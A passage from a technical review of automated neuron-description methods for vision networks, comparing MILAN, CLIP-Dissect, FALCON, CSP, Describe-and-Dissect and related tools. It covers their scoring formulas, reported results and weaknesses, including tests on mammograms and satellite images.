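| Networks trained on ImageNet | Networks trained on Places365 | 0.30 |
| Networks trained on Places365 | Networks trained on ImageNet | 0.33 |
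| Classifiers | Generators | 0.34 |
| Generators | Classifiers | 0.27 |

For comparison, MILAN scored between 0.28 and 0.52 when it trained on 90% of a network's units and described the other 10%. The two generators had the highest of these scores, 0.49 and 0.52, so their scores drop the most when MILAN has trained only on classifiers. The drop is smaller for classifiers, partly because their within-network scores were already modest. The result for the vision transformer is encouraging because mask-based methods fit such networks badly.

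Hernandez and colleagues call these tests a sanity check, not direct evidence that MILAN is useful or reliable. That seems right, because although a score of 0.35 means MILAN's wording resembles people's more than chance would predict, the annotators agree so little with each other that the score can't distinguish a good description from a mediocre one.

### Where the descriptions go wrong

Some of MILAN's errors are hard to spot. An annotator summarised what one AlexNet unit responds to as "yellow and green animals, food, instruments, and objects". MILAN described the unit as "noodle dishes" because it misidentified brass instruments as noodles. This kind of error is the most troublesome because the description is fluent and specific, so only someone who looks at the exemplar set will notice that it is wrong.

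Other descriptions are too vague or incomplete. MILAN described a generator unit for sea life as "similar color patterns", which is of little use but unlikely to mislead anyone. Its description of a unit that responds to dog faces and cupcakes left out the cupcakes.

MILAN can also describe the surroundings instead of the highlighted region. The highlighted regions in one DINO unit's exemplars show crowds of spectators, but MILAN described the unit as "athletes". The masks are supposed to prevent this, but the deeper features of a classifier draw on a wide area of the image, so information about the athletes probably still reaches the captioner.

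A random sample of MILAN's descriptions includes smaller errors. MILAN produced "diagonal lines" where a person had written "horizontal lines", and one description repeats a phrase: "sewer cover, text on a sign, text on a sign, text on".

### Three uses of the descriptions

Hernandez and colleagues argue that we should judge a description by whether it helps someone understand or change a network. They tried MILAN on three tasks.

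Hernandez et al. tested which kinds of unit matter most to a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. They scored each unit's description in seven ways: the number of nouns, verbs, adjectives and prepositions, the length, the depth of the sentence structure, and the difference in meaning between its two most dissimilar words. For each score, they switched off the highest-scoring units first, 2% at a time, and measured the network's accuracy. Accuracy fell much faster than with random removal when they removed units whose descriptions had many adjectives or prepositions. It fell more slowly than with random removal when the descriptions contained very dissimilar words, such as "vases" and "fossils" (an example from MIT News).

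The researchers conclude that units for attributes and spatial relations are relatively important. But units whose descriptions contain many adjectives are most common in the early layers, and units whose descriptions contain dissimilar words are most common in the late ones. Damage to an early layer affects every layer after it, so a unit's position may explain part of the result. A comparison with random units from the same layers would have settled whether it does.

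They also looked at one of the units whose descriptions contained dissimilar words, in this case both animals and vehicles. When they pasted a military vehicle into an unrelated picture, the classifier labeled the result "amphibian". The description had pointed to a real weakness, but the researchers picked the case by hand, as Mu and Andreas did with the igloo.

Some image datasets blur faces to protect privacy, so that networks can't learn about the people in them. A second experiment compared 12 classifiers trained on a face-blurred version of ImageNet with the same kinds of classifier trained on the ordinary version. The researchers searched MILAN's descriptions for "face", "head", "nose", "eyes" and "mouth", then checked every match by hand. They found 213 face units in the ordinary networks and 142 in those trained on blurred faces, only a third fewer. Some of the remaining units appeared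 to respond mainly to women's faces or to Asian faces.

In this audit, MILAN found candidate units and people made the final decision. Wrong descriptions therefore didn't inflate the counts, but a face unit that MILAN described in other words would not be counted. The conclusion that blurring leaves many face units in place is safe, since missed units could only add to the 142. The size of the reduction is less certain, because MILAN may have missed more units in one group of networks than in the other.

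The third experiment used MILAN's descriptions to repair a network. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on ten ImageNet classes and wrote the correct class name in the corner of half the training images. In the test images, the name in the corner was random and usually wrong. The network got 58.8% of these right, compared with 69.9% for images without the misleading text. MILAN's descriptions mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 units examined. The researchers switched off each of these 300 units alone and measured how much accuracy fell on ordinary validation images. They then removed units in order, starting with the one that had reduced accuracy least. Removing 13 units raised accuracy on the misleading images by 4.9 percentage points.

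This is the strongest evidence of the three, because the researchers tested whether the descriptions made the difference. When they ranked all units the same way but ignored the descriptions, removing units by that ranking improved accuracy by less than one point. The 4.9-point gain is somewhat optimistic, because they chose to remove 13 units by looking at results on the misleading test images, which someone repairing a real network wouldn't have. With a stopping rule based only on ordinary validation images, they would have removed 8 units and gained 3.1 points, a little over a quarter of the accuracy lost to the misleading text.

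### One black box describing another

Mu and Andreas had warned against explanations written by a second neural network. Andreas also co-authored the MILAN paper, in which Hernandez and colleagues acknowledge that MILAN explains networks with "another black-box learned model" and that the captioner may behave unexpectedly far from its training data. They describe its output as partial and potentially noisy, and recommend it as a supplement to expert review. Without marked pixels to compare it with, a reader can check a description only by looking at the exemplar set, which is the work that automatic description was meant to save.

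The annotators are another source of error. Oikarinen and colleagues found that workers on Mechanical Turk gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time when asked whether an image showed a clear concept such as a lizard. MILAN's annotators had the harder task of summarising 15 image regions in a sentence. They also saw only a unit's strongest activations, so MILAN was not trained on descriptions of weaker ones.

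Reliance on annotators also makes MILAN hard to apply to new subjects. Both *CoSy* and *LaVCa*, a 2025 paper on describing activity in the human visual cortex, name this as MILAN's main drawback. To describe units in a network for medical scans, a researcher would probably need radiologists to annotate new exemplar sets. Methods that use ready-made models avoid training on annotations, but they can still be hard to apply to new subjects. Zaigrajew and colleagues note that their training-free system needs language models and image generators that cover the subject, and that these may be lacking for medical and satellite images.

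### MAMI and DeViL

Later researchers kept MILANNOTATIONS and tried to improve the model that learns from it. *MAMI* (Fauzulhaq, Parwitayasa et al., 2024) changed only the attention step. MILAN uses one formula to weight each of the 15 images, and MAMI adds together the results of three formulas. The change was meant to handle long annotations better. Most annotations have four or five words, but they can have as many as 47.

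They used only the three networks trained on Places365 and retrained MILAN on the same data for comparison. On the three networks combined, MAMI had a BERTScore of 0.481 and a BLEU of 17.7, compared with 0.473 and 14.6 for the retrained MILAN. One unit's annotation listed the tops of buildings, part of a pizza and several other things. The retrained MILAN described the unit as "roofs and roofs" and MAMI described it as "pizza and roofs".

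However, on each individual network, at least one version with a single attention formula had a higher BERTScore than MAMI. The only evidence for adding three formulas together is therefore a gain of 0.008 on the combined data. Fauzulhaq and colleagues also didn't repeat the tests on unfamiliar networks, which are the most important tests for a tool meant to describe new networks.

*DeViL* (Dani, Rio-Torto and colleagues, 2023) replaces MILAN's small text generator with a language model already trained on a large amount of text. Training leaves the language model fixed and changes only a translation network, which turns a vision network's features into a prompt for the language model.

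DeViL was designed mainly to describe what a layer represents at one position in an image, and it can learn to do this from 3 million ordinary captioned images. A caption applies to a whole image, so training averages the features over all positions. Training also randomly leaves out some positions and layers, which prepares DeViL to describe a single position or layer. Captions generated from the last layer alone scored 73.7 on CIDEr, a measure of overlap with human captions, but only 4.7 when no layers were left out during training. At one position in an image, DeViL gave "pizza on a wooden table" for the last layer of a ResNet-50 and "a plate of food at the table" for an earlier one.

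For the comparison with MILAN, Dani and colleagues trained DeViL on MILANNOTATIONS and averaged its features over each unit's 15 masked images. Across 13 tests within and between networks, the mean BERTScore was 0.382 for DeViL and 0.362 for MILAN, and DeViL scored higher in 11 of the tests. But ClipCap, an earlier captioner that also uses a pretrained language model, scored 0.381 on the same tests. Most of the gain in BERTScore therefore seems to come from better pretrained models rather than DeViL's own design, although DeViL did clearly better than ClipCap on word-overlap measures. The comparison also doesn't show whether ordinary captions could replace annotators' descriptions of units, because this version of DeViL was trained on those descriptions.

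Using a pretrained language model introduces other errors. For one picture, CLIP's most likely answer was "American Staffordshire Terrier", with 44% confidence, but DeViL couldn't identify the breed from CLIP's features. Dani and colleagues conclude that DeViL is at fault and suspect gaps in the vocabulary of its training captions. Other descriptions include claims that no picture could show. DeViL described the features at one spot on a motorcycle as "the most popular motorcycle in the world", which must reflect the style of web captions more than the network being explained.

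## Labels matched through CLIP: CLIP-Dissect

Oikarinen and Weng released CLIP-Dissect in 2022 and presented it at ICLR in 2023. It needs no training and no human descriptions, whereas MILAN learned to describe units from about 60,000 phrases that people had written. A researcher supplies the network, a set of unlabelled images and a list of words, and a ready-made CLIP model links the images to the words.

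The main argument for this design is its flexibility. Because it needs no pixel annotations, users can add a concept by writing one more line in a text file, and they can use any collection of images as the probing set. They can also replace CLIP. Oikarinen and Weng expect their labels to improve as other groups release better models of the same type, whereas network dissection and MILAN improve only when someone collects a new dataset.

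CLIP-Dissect also works with more kinds of network than mask-based methods do, because it needs only one number for each unit on each image. Oikarinen and Weng applied it to a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. Many of the units with the clearest labels responded to places, such as kitchens and highways, even though the network was trained on object labels.

### Three steps

The first step compares every probing image with every word. CLIP's vectors for image $i$ and word $m$ are $I_i$ and $T_m$, and their inner product, a measure of similarity, goes into a table:

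$$P_{i,m} = I_i \cdot T_m$$

The table has one row per image and one column per word. It doesn't depend on the network under study, so a researcher can compute it once and reuse it for every unit.

In the second step, CLIP-Dissect runs the same images through the network and averages unit $k$'s activation map over all positions for each image. This gives a list of activations $q_k$, with one number per image.

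The third step compares this list with each column of the table. If a unit is most active on the images that CLIP rates as most similar to "bus", the "bus" column will match well. The word whose column matches best becomes the unit's label.

Oikarinen and Weng labelled five layers of a ResNet-50 with CLIP-Dissect in 3 minutes and 50 seconds on one graphics card. MILAN took 55 minutes, network dissection over 4 hours, and the search for logical formulas well over 14 hours.

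### Four measures of a match

The third step needs a similarity function, and Oikarinen and Weng compared four. The simplest is the cosine similarity between the unit's activations and the word's column. It does badly, probably because it counts every image, including the thousands that barely activate the unit.

Rank reorder rearranges the unit's activations into the order in which CLIP ranks the images for a word, then measures how much the list has changed. Suppose a unit's activations on three images are 9, 5 and 1. If CLIP ranks the images in the same order for "bus", the list stays the same and the distance is 0, the best possible score. If CLIP ranks them in reverse for "flower", the list becomes 1, 5, 9. The absolute differences from the original list are 8, 0 and 8, and the distance is the cube root of the sum of their cubes, about 10.1. The function uses only the top 5% of images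 for each unit.

The third function is weighted PMI, which MILAN uses to re-rank its descriptions. MILAN needs two trained models to estimate it, but CLIP-Dissect calculates it from the table. CLIP-Dissect turns each row into probabilities $p(t_m \mid x_i)$ with CLIP's formula, replacing $1/\tau$ with $a$. A larger $a$ gives more of the probability to the best-matching words. The exemplar set $B_k$ contains the 28 images that activate the unit most. The probability that a word fits the whole set is the product of its probabilities for these images. The score has the same form as MILAN's, and CLIP-Dissect sets $a = 2$ and $\lambda = 0.6$.

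Weighted PMI treats the top 28 images as equally certain examples and ignores the rest, although some units may respond clearly to only ten images and others to hundreds. One unsuitable image can also give a good word a low score, because a probability near zero pulls the whole product towards zero.

### SoftWPMI

The fourth function, SoftWPMI, replaces the fixed set with degrees of membership. Let $X_i$ be 1 if image $x_i$ truly belongs to the unit's exemplar set and 0 if it doesn't. The product can then run over all probing images:

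$$p(t \mid B_k) = \prod_i p(t \mid x_i)^{X_i}$$

An image outside the set contributes $p(t \mid x_i)^0 = 1$ and changes nothing. The true values of $X_i$ are unknown, so SoftWPMI takes an average over both possibilities. The factor for an image is $p(t \mid x_i)$ with probability $p(x_i \in B_k)$, and 1 otherwise, so its expected value is

$$p(x_i \in B_k)\,p(t \mid x_i) + \big(1 - p(x_i \in B_k)\big) = 1 + p(x_i \in B_k)\big(p(t \mid x_i) - 1\big)$$

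If the memberships are independent of each other, the expected value of the product is the product of these expected values. Call it $F_k(t)$:

$$F_k(t) = \prod_i \Big[1 + p(x_i \in B_k)\big(p(t \mid x_i) - 1\big)\Big]$$

The correction for general probability uses the other units in the layer. SoftWPMI averages $F_j(t)$ over all units $j$ in the set $C$ of units being labelled, which gives the full score:

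$$\mathrm{SoftWPMI}(t, k) = \log F_k(t) - \lambda \log \Big(\frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{j \in C} F_j(t)\Big)$$

MILAN penalises phrases that annotators use often, whereas SoftWPMI penalises words that fit many units in the same layer, even if those words are rare in English. A unit's label under SoftWPMI therefore depends partly on the other units in its layer.

Oikarinen and Weng set $a = 10$ and $\lambda = 1$. Membership falls in equal steps from 0.998 for the image that activates the unit most to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is 0 for all others. The doubt about membership therefore grows from 0.002 to 0.03 over these hundred images. With 20,000 words on the list, the average probability of a word is only 0.00005. At such low values, the difference in doubt means that the same small increase in probability raises the score about 15 times more on the first image than on the hundredth.

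The doubt also limits the effect of an unsuitable image, which multiplies the product by at least 0.002 instead of by zero. A word that fits none of the images gets the same minimal product for every unit, so the two terms cancel and its score is about 0. This is presumably why SoftWPMI can use the full correction, $\lambda = 1$, without favouring absurd words.

Here is a small example with invented numbers for three images and two words:

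| Image | Membership | CLIP's probability for "bus" | CLIP's probability for "vehicle" | Factor for "bus" | Factor for "vehicle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Product | | | | 0.42 | 0.225 |

For instance, the factor for "bus" on image 2 is 1 + 0.5 × (0.4 − 1) = 0.7. The first terms of the score are ln 0.42 = −0.868 for "bus" and ln 0.225 = −1.492 for "vehicle". Suppose the average product over the layer is 0.10 for "bus" and 0.30 for "vehicle", because several other units also respond to vehicles. With $\lambda = 1$, "bus" scores −0.868 + 2.303 ≈ 1.44 and "vehicle" scores −1.492 + 1.204 ≈ −0.29, so the label is "bus". The layer averages give "bus" an advantage of ln 3, or about 1.1, so "vehicle" would be the label only if its product were more than three times that of "bus".

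Image 3 is evidence against "vehicle", since CLIP gives the word a probability of 0.9 but the image isn't among those that activate the unit. SoftWPMI doesn't use this evidence, because an image with a membership of 0 always has a factor of 1.

### Tests with known answers

Each unit in a classifier's output layer stands for one class, so the class name is the correct label. Oikarinen and Weng used the 1,000 output units of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with the 1,000 class names as the word list, to compare the four functions. CIFAR-100 is a collection of small photographs in 100 everyday categories:

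| Similarity function | CIFAR-100 images | Broden images | ImageNet images | Average, including ImageNet and Broden combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 8.5% | 5.7% | 15.9% | 10.4% |
| Rank reorder | 36.3% | 57.5% | 89.8% | 68.4% |
| Weighted PMI | 23.8% | 47.1% | 87.0% | 61.2% |
| SoftWPMI | 46.2% | 70.5% | 95.0% | 76.8% |

Even cosine similarity is far more accurate than guessing, which would be right 0.1% of the time. SoftWPMI improves most on ordinary weighted PMI when the probing images differ from the network's training images. For example, CIFAR-100 may have few clear examples for a unit that detects a rare animal, so a fixed set of 28 images would include many poor ones.

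The word list matters as much as the formula. Using ImageNet images and lists of common English words, the researchers measured how close in meaning each label was to the class name. The average similarity rose from 0.42 with 3,000 words to 0.47 with 10,000 and 0.53 with 20,000. It was 0.97 when the list consisted of the class names themselves. On the 20,000-word list, SoftWPMI and weighted PMI scored almost the same.

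Output units are the easiest to name, because training pushes each one towards a single named class. The 95% figure therefore measures how well the matching step works under good conditions, and does not indicate how many hidden units have correct labels.

### Ratings of hidden units

For hidden units, Oikarinen and Weng asked two people to rate the labels. The evaluators looked at 50 random units from each of five layers in two networks. For each unit, they saw the ten images that activated it most and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether the label matched. With "maybe" counted as half a "yes", the average score was 65.5%.

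In a larger study on Mechanical Turk, three raters per unit scored labels for up to 200 units per layer, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). CLIP-Dissect's labels averaged 3.57. The first layer scored highest, at 3.83 in one network and 3.90 in the other, and the second-to-last group of layers scored lowest, at 3.33 and 3.38. Words picked at random from the list averaged 2.61 on a smaller sample of units. The labels are clearly better than random, but by less than one point because the raters were so lenient or careless.

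Oikarinen and colleagues, who include both creators of CLIP-Dissect, later criticised this kind of study. Raters see only the images that activate a unit most, so they can't tell whether other pictures of the same concept activate it too. Raters would therefore give the label "dog" the highest score for a unit that responds only to Dalmatians.

*CoSy* tests labels without human raters. An image generator makes 50 pictures from each label, and the score is the chance that one of these activates the unit more than an ordinary photograph does. In the second-to-last layer of six networks, CLIP-Dissect's average score ranged from 0.78 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance, and MILAN's from 0.44 to 0.65. INVERT, a method that chooses from the class labels of the probing images, did slightly better than CLIP-Dissect on most of the networks, but it picks labels to maximise this same score. All the methods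 did worse in earlier layers. This may be partly because abstract descriptions such as "white objects" are hard for the generator to turn into pictures.

CLIP-Dissect's own score can help identify bad labels. Labels with a SoftWPMI score above 0.16 averaged 75% in the two evaluators' ratings, compared with 53% for the rest. Oikarinen and Weng use this cutoff to count 70% of units in one network and 78% in the other as interpretable.

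The cutoff doesn't transfer easily to other images or word lists, because scores change with both. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) labelled units in 12 layers of each of four vision transformers and kept only labels that scored above their layer's average. The early layers had fewer than 100 distinct labels, many of them colours, and the late layers had about twice as many, mostly for objects, animals and plants. Only 1,450 of the 20,000 words on the list appeared as labels.

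Dorszewski and colleagues argue that the early layers' labels are no less reliable, since a similar number of units passed the cutoff in every layer. But the cutoff was each layer's average, which will usually keep a similar share of units however good or bad the labels are. The averages themselves are better evidence, and in one transformer they were almost the same in every layer (0.17, with a standard deviation of 0.01).

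### Concepts that no probing image shows

CIFAR-100 contains no pictures of dogs or birds. When Oikarinen and Weng used its images to label the output units of the ImageNet classifier, CLIP-Dissect still gave the right breed for 46 of 118 dog units and the right species for 22 of 59 bird units. Network dissection could not do this, because the IoU is zero for any concept without marked pixels. MILAN is also unlikely to do it, since it was trained on people's descriptions of what they could see.

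Two of the correct labels were for herons, and they came from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. The units probably respond to something in these pictures that herons share, such as a colour or the curve of a neck, and CLIP's vectors for the pictures must lie slightly closer to "heron" than its vectors for other pictures. SoftWPMI picks the word that fits a unit's images better than it fits other units' images by the largest margin, so it can pick "heron" even if the word doesn't fit the images well.

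This helps someone who has no suitable images, but it also means that a label can rest entirely on CLIP's associations, with no example of the concept among the images that the network processed. Labels in the output layer can be checked against the class names. Hidden units have no class names, so anyone who saw the label "heron" next to a row of dolphins would reasonably take it for a mistake. Such labels would often be wrong, since CLIP-Dissect failed to find the right breed for the other 72 dog units.

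### Stripes, water and white backgrounds

CLIP-Dissect reduces each activation map to one number, which discards location, and Oikarinen and Weng call this its main limitation. The method can't separate a feature from the objects that usually have it. It labelled one unit in the first layer of a ResNet-152 "zebra", although the unit probably detects stripes. It labelled another "underwater" when "blue" would have been closer, a mistake that human annotators also made. A third unit was active on white backgrounds, but its label didn't reflect this at all because CLIP mostly represents the subject of a picture.

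These errors matter most in early layers, where a unit can hardly respond to anything as complex as a zebra. A reader who knows this can take "zebra" to mean "stripes", but in a middle layer either label would be plausible. Still, many early labels are right. CLIP-Dissect labelled several colour units correctly and identified a text unit that MILAN had missed.

CLIP-Dissect normally returns a single word, which is too little to describe a unit with a complicated role. Oikarinen and Weng tried pairs of words, formed from the 100 best single words for each unit, but found the results inconsistent and the search slow. Linear Explanations, a later method by the same group, describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts.

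### FALCON and contrast images

One remedy for labels like "zebra" is to check whether other pictures of zebras activate the unit. If they don't, the label is wrong. FALCON, which Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations*, takes this approach.

FALCON first crops the images that activate a unit most to the regions that matter for the activation. It then uses CLIP to find the five closest captions for each crop in LAION-400m, a large collection of web captions, and scores the words in them. For one unit, the highest-scoring words were "white", "dog", "shaggy", "coat", "komondor" and "corded". Next, FALCON finds images that produce similar activity in the rest of the layer but little in this unit. These contrast images also led to "white" and "dog", so FALCON removed both words. The remaining words describe the komondor,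 a breed with a corded coat.

In a study of 115 units, crowdworkers chose FALCON's words as the best description 86.4% of the time, against 13.5% for MILAN and 0.1% for network dissection. The study's design gives FALCON an advantage, because crowdworkers were asked which description fits the active images but not the contrast images, and FALCON selects its words by the same criterion. In *CoSy*, FALCON's labels for random units scored close to chance.

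FALCON was also designed to explain only some units. Kalibhat and colleagues considered only units with strong activations on more than ten images, about 20% of the total, and even some of these had no recognisable theme. They explained more of the network by looking for images that activated two or more units at once. One unit responded to rockets and morel mushrooms, and another to fly agaric mushrooms and coral, but the images that activated both showed only morels.

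Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, brought contrast images back to single units. They consider FALCON impractical because its thresholds need careful tuning for each network and because it deletes words outright, even those that are partly right. Their method, CSP, pairs each of the unit's 30 top images with the most similar image, according to CLIP, on which the unit's activation is below average. It then removes from the first image's vector what the two have in common:

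$$v = \phi(x^+) - \gamma \, \langle \phi(x^+), \phi(x^-) \rangle \, \phi(x^-)$$

Here $\phi(x^+)$ and $\phi(x^-)$ are the CLIP vectors of the active image and its partner, and $\gamma$ sets how much of their shared component to remove, from none at 0 to all of it at 1. CSP adds up the results, weighted by activation, and selects the word whose vector best fits the sum.

One unit's top images nearly all showed spiders on webs. Other methods chose labels such as "spider", but CSP chose "spider web" because the contrast images contained spiders and insects without webs. Pictures of webs activated the unit strongly, consistent with CSP's label. CSP can also remove too much. For a unit that responds to elephants, the contrast images showed other animals in the same habitat, and CSP chose "elephant tree", a plant. Setting $\gamma$ to 0.5 changed the label to "African elephant".

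Bouanani and colleagues compared CSP with CLIP-Dissect on two ResNets and two sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to re-express a layer's activity as many features, few of them active at once. They generated pictures from each label and divided the unit's average activation on them by its highest activation on real images. These are the averages over 200 units per network:

| Network | CLIP-Dissect | CSP | CLIP-Dissect with extra candidate labels |
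|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 36.2% | 37.1% | 40.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 31.1% | 34.4% | 38.9% |
| Sparse autoencoder, type 1 | 53.2% | 57.2% | 57.8% |
| Sparse autoencoder, type 2 | 33.4% | 34.7% | 33.3% |

CSP is ahead everywhere, but by at most four points. For the last column, the researchers added labels that a vision-language model generated from each unit's active and contrast images. On three of the four networks, adding these labels improved CLIP-Dissect's score more than switching to CSP with the original list would have. Much of CLIP-Dissect's error therefore seems to come from words missing from the list, which a user can add without changing the method.

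### Mammograms and skin lesions

Oikarinen and Weng warn that CLIP-Dissect may fail on subjects that CLIP doesn't cover, such as astronomical images. One solution is to use a CLIP model trained on the subject, which Kalibhat and colleagues suggested for chest X-rays in 2023.

The CLIP model, the probing images and the word list must all suit the subject. Dorszewski and colleagues also studied networks they had retrained to classify blood cells, but they probed them with everyday photographs from ImageNet and Broden and kept the list of common English words. These labels can show which everyday concepts remain after retraining, but they show little about how the networks tell blood cells apart.

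In *Mammo-CLIP Dissect*, Salahuddin, Dorszewski and colleagues (2025) changed all three for breast X-rays. They probed with mammograms and used Mammo-CLIP, a model trained on mammograms and radiology reports. They worked with two radiologists to list 763 concepts, of which 369 were about mammography and the rest were everyday words for comparison.

They report that a network trained on mammograms has many more mammography concepts than one trained on ImageNet, which received labels such as "Shih-Tzu" and "goblet". However, they used a different model to label each network. For the ImageNet network, the labeling model combined an image encoder trained on ImageNet with a text encoder trained on biomedical text, and the two had apparently never been trained to match images with text. Labels like "goblet" may therefore reflect flaws in the labeling model more than the network itself.

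The individual units are more informative. For one unit in the mammography network, the five best-scoring concepts all contained the word "calcification", and the top five images all showed calcifications, small deposits of calcium that can be a sign of cancer. A radiologist confirmed three of the five concepts. Of the other two, "secretory calcification" did not appear in the images, and "stable calcification" can't be identified from a single image because it means the calcification hasn't changed since an earlier examination.

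A second unit had four concepts about breast implants among its top five, including "peri-implant fluid", which mammograms don't show. Four of its top five images contained implants. This is limited evidence that the unit responds to implants, because half of the 84 probing images contained them, and a unit that responds at random would have at least four in its top five about 18% of the time.

Salahuddin and colleagues suspect that a single keyword such as "implant" or "calcification" determines the match and that the rest of the phrase has little effect, though in medicine the rest is often the important part. After they retrained the network to detect suspicious calcifications, it gained labels for several harmless types, such as "eggshell calcification", and lost "amorphous calcification", which can indicate cancer. They can't tell whether the network had changed in this way or the labels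 had only shifted between phrases with the same keyword.

Bouanani and colleagues ran a test on skin images, using a sparse autoencoder trained on WhyLesion-CLIP, a CLIP model for skin lesions. They had no suitable image generator, so they took other images and measured how well each unit's activations correlated with the scores for the unit's label from DermLIP, another dermatology model. With only the eight diagnoses in the dataset as candidate labels, CLIP-Dissect had the highest average correlation, 0.21, against 0.12 for CSP and 0.17 for CSP with $\gamma = 0.5$. CSP did badly because the active and contrast images were so alike that subtracting one from the other removed most of the useful information.

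They then had GPT-5.2 suggest more specific labels, since smaller models had produced generic ones. CLIP-Dissect's correlation rose only to 0.23, while CSP with $\gamma = 0.5$ reached 0.25. With 64 units and standard errors of about 0.02, this difference doesn't show that either method is better. For one unit, CSP produced the label "longitudinal nail streaks", while several other methods produced labels for the imaging technique, which was the same in the contrast images. The correlations depend on a second CLIP-type model, so they can't reveal mistakes that both models make.

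## Descriptions written and tested by language models in vision: Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA

MILAN described a unit for brass instruments as "noodle dishes" because its captioner misread the pictures and the method had no step to check whether noodles activate the unit. Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA address both weaknesses by using general-purpose models to interpret the images and generating new pictures to test a description before accepting it.

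MILAN's captioner learned to describe units from only about 20,000 examples, whereas general-purpose captioners and language models learn from vast amounts of web data. Bai, Iyer and colleagues give some evidence that this difference matters in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, which introduced Describe-and-Dissect. They described the output units of an ImageNet classifier with both methods and measured how close each description was in meaning to the class name. On a scale where 1 means identical, Describe-and-Dissect averaged 0.46 and MILAN 0.28. Like CLIP-Dissect, Describe-and-Dissect needs no training and can use better models as they appear.

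Testing matters because the images that activate a unit usually have several things in common. Photographs of sharks nearly all contain blue water, for example, so they can't show whether a unit responds to the shark or the water, but a picture of a shark on a beach could. Tamar Rott Shaham, one of MAIA's creators, says in MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* that existing methods "merely label or visualize data in a one-shot process".

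### The three steps of Describe-and-Dissect

Describe-and-Dissect first takes the images that activate a unit most, crops them to the regions where the unit is active, and adds the crops to the probing set. It keeps the full images too, because some units respond to a whole scene. Bai and colleagues criticise FALCON for missing such units because it uses only crops.

In the second step, the method picks the images and crops with the highest average activation, and the image captioning model BLIP captions each one. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a language model given only these captions, then writes five candidate descriptions of what most of them share.

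The third step chooses among the candidates. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, makes ten pictures from each one. The network under study processes all 50, and the method ranks them by how strongly they activate the unit. For each candidate, it takes the five best-ranked pictures, squares their ranks and averages the squares. The candidate with the lowest average comes first. The final score for candidate $j$ is

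$$\mathrm{score}_j = (N - r_j)\,E_j$$

where $N$ is the number of candidates and $r_j$ is the candidate's place, from 1 to 5. $E_j$ is the average similarity, according to CLIP, between the candidate's pictures and the real images that activate the unit. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Candidate | Ranks of its five best pictures | Average square | $N - r_j$ | $E_j$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
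| swimming shark | 1, 2, 4, 5, 8 | 22.0 | 4 | 0.70 | 2.80 |
| large fish | 3, 6, 7, 10, 12 | 67.6 | 3 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| underwater scenes | 9, 11, 13, 14, 16 | 164.6 | 2 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| blue backgrounds | 15, 18, 20, 22, 25 | 411.6 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| boats | 17, 30, 33, 35, 40 | 1,020.6 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

The pictures for "underwater scenes" are the most similar to the real images, but that description isn't chosen because they activate the unit less than pictures of sharks do. The activation ranking usually determines which description is chosen. The second-ranked candidate can be chosen only if its similarity is more than a third higher than that of the first.

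### What each step contributes

Bai and colleagues tested the selection step on 50 random units from each of four layers of a ResNet-50. They collected 400 ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, and compared the selected description with the first candidate on the language model's list:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 3.54 | 3.77 | 4.00 | 4.02 | 3.84 |
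| Selected candidate | 3.54 | 4.00 | 4.24 | 4.13 | 3.97 |

The overall gain from selection is only 0.13 points. The researchers suggest that selection makes no difference in the first layer because its units respond to simple features, so the five candidates are much alike. In layer 2, selection changed one label from "visual elements" to "colorful festive settings", which is more informative. The ratings may understate the value of selection if raters saw only a unit's top images, as in the researchers' main crowd study, because selection checks descriptions against new images.

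The other steps have mostly been judged by example. The project page for *Describe-and-Dissect* shows a unit whose candidate descriptions included irrelevant surroundings until the crops were added. Without the language model's summary, the candidates were captions of single images, and some repeated nonsensical phrases. The choice of captioner seemed to matter less. Labels produced with BLIP-2, a newer model, had an average similarity of 87% to the originals, although BLIP-2 missed some simple features in early layers.

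Describe-and-Dissect also reports a test that replaced BLIP's captions with single words that CLIP chose from a list of 20,000. For output units, the labels' similarity to the class names fell only from 0.459 to 0.447, because these units stand for single objects, which a word list covers well. In the middle layers, the paper describes single words as much too limiting, but it supports this with examples, not measurements. Crowdworkers preferred the full method's labels to those of three older methods.

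### Satellite images

Bai and colleagues also used their descriptions to choose which units to remove from a network. They studied Tile2Vec, which turns aerial photographs into vectors that a separate classifier uses to identify crops and other land cover. They removed units whose descriptions resembled no other unit's, on the theory that such units are hard to interpret and matter less, and retrained the classifier. After they removed 59% of the units in one layer, accuracy was 72.0%, compared with 71.6% for the full network and 70.0% after random removal. The difference from random removal is small, partly because the classifier could adapt to the missing units.

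A second experiment is harder to interpret. In a network that classifies satellite images, 42% of the units in the last group of layers had labels about fishing. Removing them left accuracy on all ten classes unchanged. The probing set included everyday photographs as well as satellite images, so these units may respond to kinds of pictures that are absent from the network's real task. Another 30% had labels about pink or purple, and removing those cut accuracy from 95.3% to 24.3%. The researchers call these colours spurious correlations, but the drop shows only that the network depends on the units, not that the labels are right or that colour is a bad guide to land cover.

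### How MAIA runs experiments

Describe-and-Dissect tests its five candidate descriptions once and returns one of them even if all are wrong. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) presents MAIA, which can use a failed test to form a new hypothesis. MAIA is built around GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. GPT-4V writes short Python programs and receives the results of running them.

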